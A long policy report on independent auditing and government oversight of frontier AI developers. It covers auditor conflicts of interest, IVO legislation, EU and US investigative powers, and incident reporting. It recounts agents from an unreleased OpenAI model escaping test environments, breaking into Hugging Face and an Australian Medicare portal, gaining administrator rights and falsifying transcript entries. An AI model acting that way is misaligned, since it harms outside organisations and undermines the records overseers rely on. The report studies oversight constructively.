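Under the new rules, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, a fall of about 80 percent. They still did so for roughly 6 percent of readings.

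In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The improvement held when the economists compared each of these firms' reports under one set with its own reports under the other, so the reform had not simply brought in more honest firms.

Some of the apparently false reports may have been accurate on the day of the audit. Plants knew when the auditor would come and could run their filters or ease off the boilers, whereas the colleges arrived unannounced. But Duflo and colleagues expected plants to do this more under the new rules, when the auditor was likely to report what he found, so this behaviour cannot easily explain why false passes fell.

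About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Where a regulator never punishes anyone, better audits might improve the reports without reducing pollution.

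### What the trial cannot separate

The trial introduced the random assignment of auditors, the central payment and the re-checks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The new fee was nearly twice the usual price, which may have mattered by itself because an auditor with a well-paid job has more to lose. The pay for accuracy began a year later. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that it helped independently, but this evidence did not come from a randomized comparison.

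They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe if nobody re-checked the readings. Re-checks would do little if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to cover the measurements. A government that copied only the cheapest part should therefore not expect an 80 percent fall in false reports.

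Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors or countries. Pollution audits also have a legal limit and a standard way to measure against it, which most safety audits lack. And the trial lasted only two years, which may have been too short for plants and auditors to find ways around the new rules.

As of 2013, the economists knew of no law that had fundamentally changed private auditors' incentives. After several American accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under a supervisory board, which can fine them and decides who may audit those companies. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not. Gujarat's old scheme had such a rule, but the audits were still unreliable, perhaps because plants could switch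 from one lenient auditor to another.

### Energy Department contractors that audited their own costs

The US Department of Energy used to let the contractors that run its laboratories and weapons plants use their own employees as auditors. These contractors can withdraw money directly from federal accounts without first sending an invoice, so audits after payment are the department's main protection against improper charges. These audits concern money, not safety, but the conflict of interest is the same.

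In the early 1990s the department's inspector general had too few staff to finish the audits promptly. GAO's *Inspector General’s Budget Estimates for Audits of Certain Contractors’ Costs Need Improvement* describes the solution, a "cooperative audit strategy" that the inspector general piloted in 1992 and adopted in 1994. Each contractor's internal auditors examined the costs the contractor had claimed, and the inspector general made a limited assessment of their work. GAO had warned beforehand about the appearance of conflicts of interest and recommended considering alternatives such as Defense Department auditors or outside firms.

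The strategy lasted almost thirty years. In 2019 GAO reported that contractors had left more than $3.4 billion in subcontract costs unaudited over ten years, although the rules required audits. The government's six-year period for recovering some of those costs had already passed. The inspector general reviewed the strategy nine times between 2017 and 2021 and found that the internal audits did not adequately evaluate the contractors' costs. Its final report, in April 2021, cited gaps in coverage, a lack of independence and departures from auditing standards.

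These findings mostly concern work that the internal auditors did not do. Unlike the Gujarat trial, they do not show that anyone reported a false result, and a staff shortage could explain some of the gaps. But a contractor has little reason to hire more people to look for money it would have to pay back.

The inspector general now runs a division that audits the contracts independently, using its own staff, auditors from the Defense and Interior departments, and a private accounting firm. The firm works for the inspector general, so a contractor that dislikes its findings cannot replace it.

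The inspector general first estimated that independent audits would require 87 staff and $18.7 million a year, but by the office's 2025 budget request the figure had risen to $43.7 million. That is still only about 0.12 percent of the $36.7 billion the department committed to these contracts in fiscal year 2023. By December 2024, the other agencies and the accounting firm had completed 14 audits covering 11 contracts, but the new division's own staff had completed none.

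### Licensed verifiers for AI developers

Most current proposals for AI audits let the developer choose the auditor. The best known would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check whether developers meet safety goals. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) essay in AI Frontiers, traces the idea to several people, including Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball. Under Hadfield's "regulatory markets", developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds accountable. Ball calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

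In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets safety outcomes, companies build AI systems, and competing independent verification organizations (IVOs) check whether the systems meet those outcomes. Participation is voluntary in Fathom's version, and companies that take part earn a mark of trust and more legal certainty.

The case for IVOs rests on the shortage of public expertise. Developers understand their systems better than legislators do, and a rule that Congress fixes today may be out of date before it takes effect. Supporters expect private verifiers to stay closer to the technology, and competition to keep their methods current. But competition improves audits only if the buyers want good ones. In Gujarat, the plants wanted a pass at a low price, and auditors competed to supply it.

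### The FRONTIER Act and the state laws

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management. The IVOs would report to federal overseers. The bill succeeds a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act and is not yet law. According to the LawAI essay, developers will probably select and pay the IVOs under this and similar schemes.

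Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on IVOs, SB 813, on 9 September 2026, though the LawAI essay counts it as a failed bill. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for becoming an IVO by 1 January 2028, along with procedures for suspending or removing one. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The law does not require any company to hire an IVO.

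Earlier drafts of California's SB 813 gave companies a stronger reason to hire an auditor. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a version that granted civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. Another draft, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it. Fewer developers may now seek certification, but they also have less to gain from finding a lenient certifier.

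A companion law, AB 1405, regulates anyone who audits whether a company's AI controls comply with California law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bans unregistered auditors from doing this work starting 1 January 2029. To register, an auditor pays a fee and describes its methods and qualifications, but does not have to pass a test. Auditors may not check work they designed, and they may not assign anyone to audit a company where that person held a relevant job in the previous 12 months.

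An earlier draft of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they can start negotiating with the company the day after it ends.

The law deals with one problem of limited access by requiring the auditor's report to describe any important gaps in the evidence or systems available to the auditor. But the auditor has to give the report only to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

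Illinois went further than California by making audits compulsory. Under SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check their internal controls and their compliance with the act (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

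In Illinois, the developer of a frontier AI system pays its auditor, but the two cannot have any other financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

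The Illinois audit mainly asks whether a developer has followed the act and its own published safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. An IVO is supposed to test the product itself. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom article in the Washington Examiner, compares this to an independent crash test. The comparison fits private verifiers imperfectly, because the US government's car safety regulator runs crash tests itself.

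| Measure | Who selects the auditor? | Who pays? | Who licenses it? | Who can remove it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer | Federal licence | Unclear | House bill, introduced July 2026 |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | The company may, at market rates | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | The agency can suspend or end the designation; the company can hire another IVO | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
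| California AB 1405 | The company | The company may pay reasonable compensation | The same agency registers auditors | The agency can strike an auditor off after notice and a chance to respond; the company can hire another | Enacted 9 September 2026; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | No licence apparent; the auditor must show competence | The developer, presumably, when it hires for the next year | Enacted 2026; audits from 1 January 2028 |

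California has set up supervision of auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Illinois requires the audit, though it seems to leave the supervision of auditors to the general law. Connecticut's new AI law creates a pilot in which the consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it. Virginia has ordered a study.

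### The objection that developers hire their own referees

LawAI argues in the AI Frontiers essay that these schemes have a central flaw: an IVO that developers select and pay has a financial reason to lower its standards. The rules against fees that depend on the result don't remove this reason, because the developer can still hire a different IVO next year.

Freedman and Hadfield defend the FRONTIER Act in Fortune (2026) by comparing it with other industries. They say that Boeing does not decide alone whether an aircraft is ready to fly, drug companies do not have the final say on their own trials, and public companies cannot give their own accounts a clean audit. These examples support outside checks in general, but they answer LawAI less well. Public companies hire and pay their financial auditors, which Duflo and colleagues cite as an example of the same conflict of interest, and Boeing's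 own employees approved much of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf.

A stronger reply is that the government can take away an IVO's licence. In the invented example above, a lenient auditor risked $10 million to protect $1 million from one client. An IVO with ten clients would lose all of them along with its licence, so it has more reason to be careful. The threat works only if the government is likely to discover a bad audit and willing to act on it. If only two or three IVOs can do the work, a government may hesitate to suspend one, just as it may hesitate to close the only plant that makes a vaccine.

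LawAI would rather require developers to carry liability insurance. This avoids the auditor's conflict of interest because an insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay for the resulting harm. The insurer therefore wants an accurate assessment even if the developer does not.

However, insurers have been moving out of this market. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says they lack the data on past losses needed to set prices. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents and a federal backstop for catastrophic losses too large for private insurers. But insurers would have less of their own money at stake in the accidents the backstop covered, so LawAI's argument is weaker for the worst risks. CSIS also recommends licensing IVOs, so the two approaches can be combined. For example, an insurer could hire an IVO to inspect a developer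 before selling it a policy.

### Private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors but share some of LawAI's concerns. They call for auditors to disclose all financial relationships, and for standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They would also require a waiting period for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction. They call for urgent exploration of ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

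One proposal would place a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" above the auditors, modelled on the board that Sarbanes-Oxley created for accountants. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also repeat a random share of each auditor's tests, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Repeating tests could be easier for AI in one way, because a second team can test an identical copy of the model if the developer keeps one, whereas the smoke from a chimney is gone by the next visit. Judging the results would be harder, since there is seldom an agreed limit to compare them with.

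The supporters of private audits have interests of their own. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the funders of Brundage's institute, AVERI, include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company. AVERI has also received donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. In the same article, Brundage suggested that businesses might demand audits before they buy AI models. That would reduce the conflict of interest if the customers also helped choose the auditor, because a false pass would harm them.

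### Public bodies for the most sensitive tests

Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. These tests involve the most sensitive information, and a missed danger could hurt people who have no contract with the developer. Private firms under public supervision could run black-box tests and check a company's management and security.

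The disagreement with Brundage and colleagues is partly about capacity. Stein and colleagues give a first, rough estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees to audit AI, as it does for nuclear safety and medicines. The Energy Department's cost of auditing about two dozen contractors more than doubled within a few years, which suggests that such estimates can be too low. The $43.7 million a year for these audits is over four times the budget of the US government's centre for testing AI models.

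A private market could grow faster, because companies can raise salaries without waiting for a legislature. It also spreads the work among several organisations, so one agency's blind spot or political difficulties would not affect every audit. But Stein and colleagues did not measure whether public auditors do better. The inspector general's new division had finished no audits after three years, while the outside auditors it supervised had finished 14.

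A government can also appoint private auditors. Stein and colleagues suggest that a public body pick a firm with the right expertise for each audit from a pool, and that public money and industry fees together pay for the work. Developers would then help to fund their auditors without choosing them. A lottery like Gujarat's would be less practical for AI, because a specialist in biological weapons may know little about cyberattacks and only a few firms may be qualified for either.

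Few firms are qualified to do these audits, and many of them already test models for the developers. A firm that the government assigns to audit a developer this year might hope for a private contract from that developer next year. That hope could bias the audit in the developer's favor unless the government also limits the other work its auditors can accept.

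## Legal powers to demand information and to halt an AI system

An honest auditor with full access can find a fault, but the developer can ignore the finding unless somebody has the authority to enforce it. That authority is of little use if the government doesn't know that anything has happened. When a brake fails on a passenger train, the people on board tell the transport agency. But if an AI agent escapes from a test and enters another organisation's computers, the organisation may not notice, and the developer may take weeks to find out.

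### Five steps from an incident to a repair

After an incident, an overseer has to learn that it happened, obtain the records, establish the cause, order a change and check that the change worked. If it gets the cause wrong, it will probably order the wrong change.

Suppose an AI agent has copied files from a hospital's server. The hospital's logs may show that someone took the files and where the connection came from, but the developer holds the transcript of the agent's commands and reasoning, which shows whether the agent was following instructions. The developer also holds the model and the training records that investigators need to work out why the agent did it. An official who wants to halt every model with the same fault must know which models the developer runs, including those only its employees use. Verifying a repair requires running the repaired model under the conditions that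 caused the trouble, and usually only the developer can recreate them.

The hospital's logs still matter because they are the only account of the incident that the developer did not write. A regulator could use them to contradict a developer's claim that its agent took nothing, but not to find out how many other servers the agent had entered.

The table compares what the EU and the US federal government can do at each step.

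| Step | What the developer holds | EU | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of the incident | Alerts from its monitoring and results of its own searches | Developers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents | No general duty to report; California and New York have their own laws |
| Obtain the records | Transcripts, logs and internal reports | Article 91: requests for documents and information | Voluntary cooperation, or document demands in a particular inquiry |
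| Establish the cause | The model, its training history and the staff who ran it | Article 92: evaluations, with outside experts if needed | Tests of models that a developer chooses to submit |
| Order a change | Knowledge of which models share the fault | Article 93: corrective measures, restriction, withdrawal or recall | No power designed for AI models |
| Verify it | The repaired model and the original test conditions | A further request or evaluation | Another test, if the developer agrees |

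### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Until then, the Commission had depended on developers' goodwill. By May, OpenAI had offered it access to the GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no such offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The British institute, UK AISI, had already tested Mythos despite having no regulatory powers, so a tester that developers trust can sometimes get access sooner than a regulator.

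Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can now ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company remains responsible for the answers even if its lawyers supply them.

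The AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. Article 92, as published on ai-act-law.eu, allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and to request access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code". MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules also listed model weights and hosting infrastructure.

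*Article 93* gives the European Commission the power to order changes. The Commission may ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, such as keeping documentation. It may also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so it must first be able to examine the model closely. Finally, it may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The text does not require an evaluation for this, though the Commission would still have to show that the step was necessary and appropriate. A developer can instead offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter.

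These requests have financial force. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules, withholds information, blocks an evaluation or ignores a requested measure. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* gives the maximum as 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal for a company with sales of

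€15 million / 0.03 = €500 million

so the percentage decides the maximum for a large developer. An invented company with sales of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. If withdrawing its best model would cost it €1 billion, the fine would be cheaper than obeying, though defiance could bring further fines and lose it customers.

A model that only its developer's employees use is not on the market, so the developer has nothing to withdraw or recall. The Commission would have to rely on its other powers to change how the developer handles the model.

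### The first European requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. It sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November. She said the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. It had learned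 of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A legal power to demand information cannot solve that problem, because a company can disclose only what it knows or can find. A developer that has searched a tenth of its logs can truthfully report three incidents when there were thirty. The Commission would learn more if it also asked how the developer had searched its data and how much of it the search had covered.

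KultureGeek reports that both companies' replies reached the Commission on 24 November. In December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg they expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no fine.

The act also may not cover these incidents, because it generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that specialists therefore doubt the act applies. A Commission official, however, said it could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

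Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the incidents may show a failure to assess risk during internal research. KultureGeek points to Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development. This argument seems stronger because it concerns the developer's own precautions and doesn't depend on whether an escaped agent counts as a product. But the Commission would still have to show that the duty covered the particular model, which is hard if the developer never meant to release it.

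### What the US government can ask for

Developers give CAISI models to examine under the American testing agreements, but they can withdraw, and the centre cannot block a release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, adds a second voluntary arrangement.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs several agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with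 AI Developers* gives 1 August as the deadline for designing this framework.

Trump's AI executive order seeks 30 days of government access to frontier models, while an earlier draft had allowed 90, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, roughly the time the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations, but a developer may offer fewer.

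The order does not empower officials to stop a release if they find something alarming, and its text rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing or clearance. Officials can warn the developer and try to persuade it to wait. They might succeed, since the government is a large customer and showed in its dispute with Anthropic how hard it can press a supplier. But such pressure has no fixed standard that a developer could meet or a court could review.

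The 30 days also count back from a planned release, and a developer may have no plan to release a research model. The order lets developers ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, but they have to raise the question themselves. A criminal case would not easily make up for these limits. The order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but the main computer-crime offences generally require intent.

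The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake, and the order gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres are restricted in the outside work they can do and take no money from the developers they would assess. This would improve the assessments, but developers could still decline to take part.

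In September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press described it as an agreement by which the companies would police themselves. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. No court can enforce it, but it may still be useful because journalists, investors and employees can hold a company to a specific public promise.

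### What the state laws require developers to report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will require them to report within 72 hours once it takes effect on 1 January 2027. These are legal duties, unlike the federal arrangements. But Goyal and colleagues found that California's definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow to cover the attack on Hugging Face.

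Developers test their models constantly, so an agency that received a report of every odd result might miss the serious ones. A narrow definition of what must be reported helps prevent this, but one based on death, injury or catastrophic risk leaves out near misses, which can warn a regulator before anyone is harmed. The Energy Department's contractors had to record near misses but often ranked them too low.

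The laws also direct reports to a state agency, but they do not by themselves ensure that the owner of a server in another country is told about an intrusion, as an incident in Australia shows.

### The break-in at the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an unreleased OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to obtain non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

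Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of old test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address kept for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

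Counting in Australian dates, the weakness therefore stayed open after the break-in for

54 + 29 + 5 = 88 days

OpenAI apparently didn't know for up to 54 days, then knew for at least 29 days without telling anyone in Australia, and the agency took another five days to act. If OpenAI had faced a 72-hour reporting deadline from 12 August, the agency would have heard 26 days sooner. With a 15-day deadline, it would have heard 14 days sooner. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because a duty to report cannot begin before the developer notices.

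Neither American law would have applied anyway. New York's was not yet in force, and California's definition almost certainly does not cover taking statistics without causing any injury.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He said it had learned that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

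An early warning lets the recipient check its own records, although waiting for facts is understandable because a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. Once Services Australia knew where to look, its staff searched the portal's logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI's email described, a search they could have started weeks earlier.

The government was slow too. Its AI Safety Institute and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The agency's security chief had not contacted the institute until a ministerial adviser asked about it and noted that "we will get asked when they were advised". The security chief also wanted OpenAI to agree not to announce the breach without the government's consent. An overseer can have its own reasons for keeping an incident quiet, and mandatory reports to a government do not guarantee that the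 public will hear of the incident.

### Searching for incidents nobody has noticed

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its archives after the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon said the company was reviewing runs going back to November 2025. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The search covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 specialised chips and cost more than $500,000 a day.

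At that price, the annual budget of the American testing centre would pay for

$10 million / $500,000 = 20 days

A public body cannot realistically repeat such a search. It could ask for the search method and plant a few known incidents in the data to see whether the method finds them. Its own staff could also read a random sample of the runs the company judged harmless.

Faster detection would reduce the need to search old records. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time and an alarm sounds if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this allowed the company to warn New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours. One fast report is encouraging, but it is little evidence about the incidents an alarm might miss. Anthropic told the committee that it had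 reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. The committee heard no evidence from an independent check of either search.

Australia has responded with a task force and a rapid review by government agencies. In October it was considering whether the hack had broken Australian law and whether to require reporting of AI-related security incidents. OpenAI supports mandatory reporting because the company would then know what governments expect. The government plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. The Minister for Government Services released the emails and messages on 23 November, after a senator requested them, so parliament could examine the government's conduct in more detail than OpenAI's.

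### How OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents peaked between 11 and 13 July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked the company, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

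According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI said in an August talk that it had asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Records held by Hugging Face, the victim, thus helped OpenAI understand what its own system had done.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments before the attack. A reporting law could have brought those signs to a regulator's attention only if OpenAI's staff had recognised them.

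### What the outside investigators received

OpenAI invited the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually clear about what its three investigators received and what they could not establish.

They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning, and copies of over 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI paid no fee but gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis.

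OpenAI chose the evidence for the investigators' first visit, which was planned for two days. They worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler rule, which picked out any agent that had used the main message board. A developer that wanted to hide something would hardly have done this. But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on its willingness to provide a better sample.

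They tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This is a good check, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and the check could not detect an agent missing from both.

### What the investigators could not check

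The agents themselves caused some of the gaps. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that held the message board, and OpenAI made its copy a day later. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed or deleted important messages, but could not rule it out. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. They found no case of an agent rewriting its record to hide something larger, though a successful attempt might leave no trace.

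The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

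The other 95 percent or so were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI said it had never intended for production. The investigators could not run it, because OpenAI had switched it off, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test a theory about why the model had behaved as it did.

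The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread and whether the planned repairs were adequate. It also covered events only up to 13 July, which left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigation established much about what the agents had done and the reasons they gave for it, but left the root cause and the repairs to OpenAI.

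In its own technical report, OpenAI promised tighter network protections, closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning and a central team for incidents. It also concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. The investigators did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it.

OpenAI had the right to redact METR's report and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private version. METR writes that, beyond what the report notes, OpenAI cut nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also discloses that it depends on good relations with developers and worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected its "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. Few auditors admit to such pressure.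 The admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows why invited investigations have limits.

In late July, before the investigators first visited OpenAI, METR called for deeper inquiries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says these should examine whether particular training runs taught the model to misbehave and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. A commenter on the report's LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a law forcing developers to accept investigations after serious incidents, with access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

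Employees may speak less freely to an investigator who can compel answers and cause trouble for their company. METR reported that the nine researchers who talked to it were forthcoming. A law could protect some of this candour by separating the search for causes from decisions about penalties, as accident investigators commonly do.

### Who ordered the training pauses

Developers stopped some of their work several times in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around its internet restrictions, then suspended most other work in which its most capable models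 use tools. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

The companies announced the pauses as their own decisions, and no public body is known to have ordered any of them. OpenAI's September pause also covered training and testing inside the company, which a European order to withdraw a model could not have done.

The decisions were made under outside pressure. By the end of September, OpenAI faced questions from Australia and the European Union, and a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers when OpenAI disclosed that breach. Such pressure gives a company reasons to act before anyone forces it to, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted.

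The developer also decides when a voluntary pause ends. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. It may set a high standard, but it judges its own safeguards, and every week of delay hurts its business. A regulator that had ordered the pause could have stated in advance the conditions for restarting and asked for evidence that OpenAI had met them. The regulator would have needed computing logs to confirm that training had stopped.

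The American inquiries could still bring out some of this evidence. Virkkunen said in November that several US states were investigating as well. The FTC can compel a company to produce documents, a power that neither the testing agreements nor the executive order provides. But its investigations are normally confidential, so the public may learn little from this one unless it leads to a case or a settlement.

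## Public laboratories, resident inspectors and embedded assessors

An investigation starts after something has gone wrong, and investigators have to work with whatever records the company kept. An overseer can also try to learn more beforehand. The transport agency in the brake example could build its own test rig, station an inspector in the manufacturer's workshop, or arrange for independent engineers to work there. Each would reduce a different part of the agency's dependence on the manufacturer.

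### Testing in a public laboratory

With its own rig, the agency no longer needs the manufacturer to run the test or explain the result, but it still needs a brake to test. Public bodies that test AI models are in a similar position. They can build up their own staff and methods, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model.

UK AISI has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of its American counterpart, CAISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the two bodies did with the company's products in 2025.

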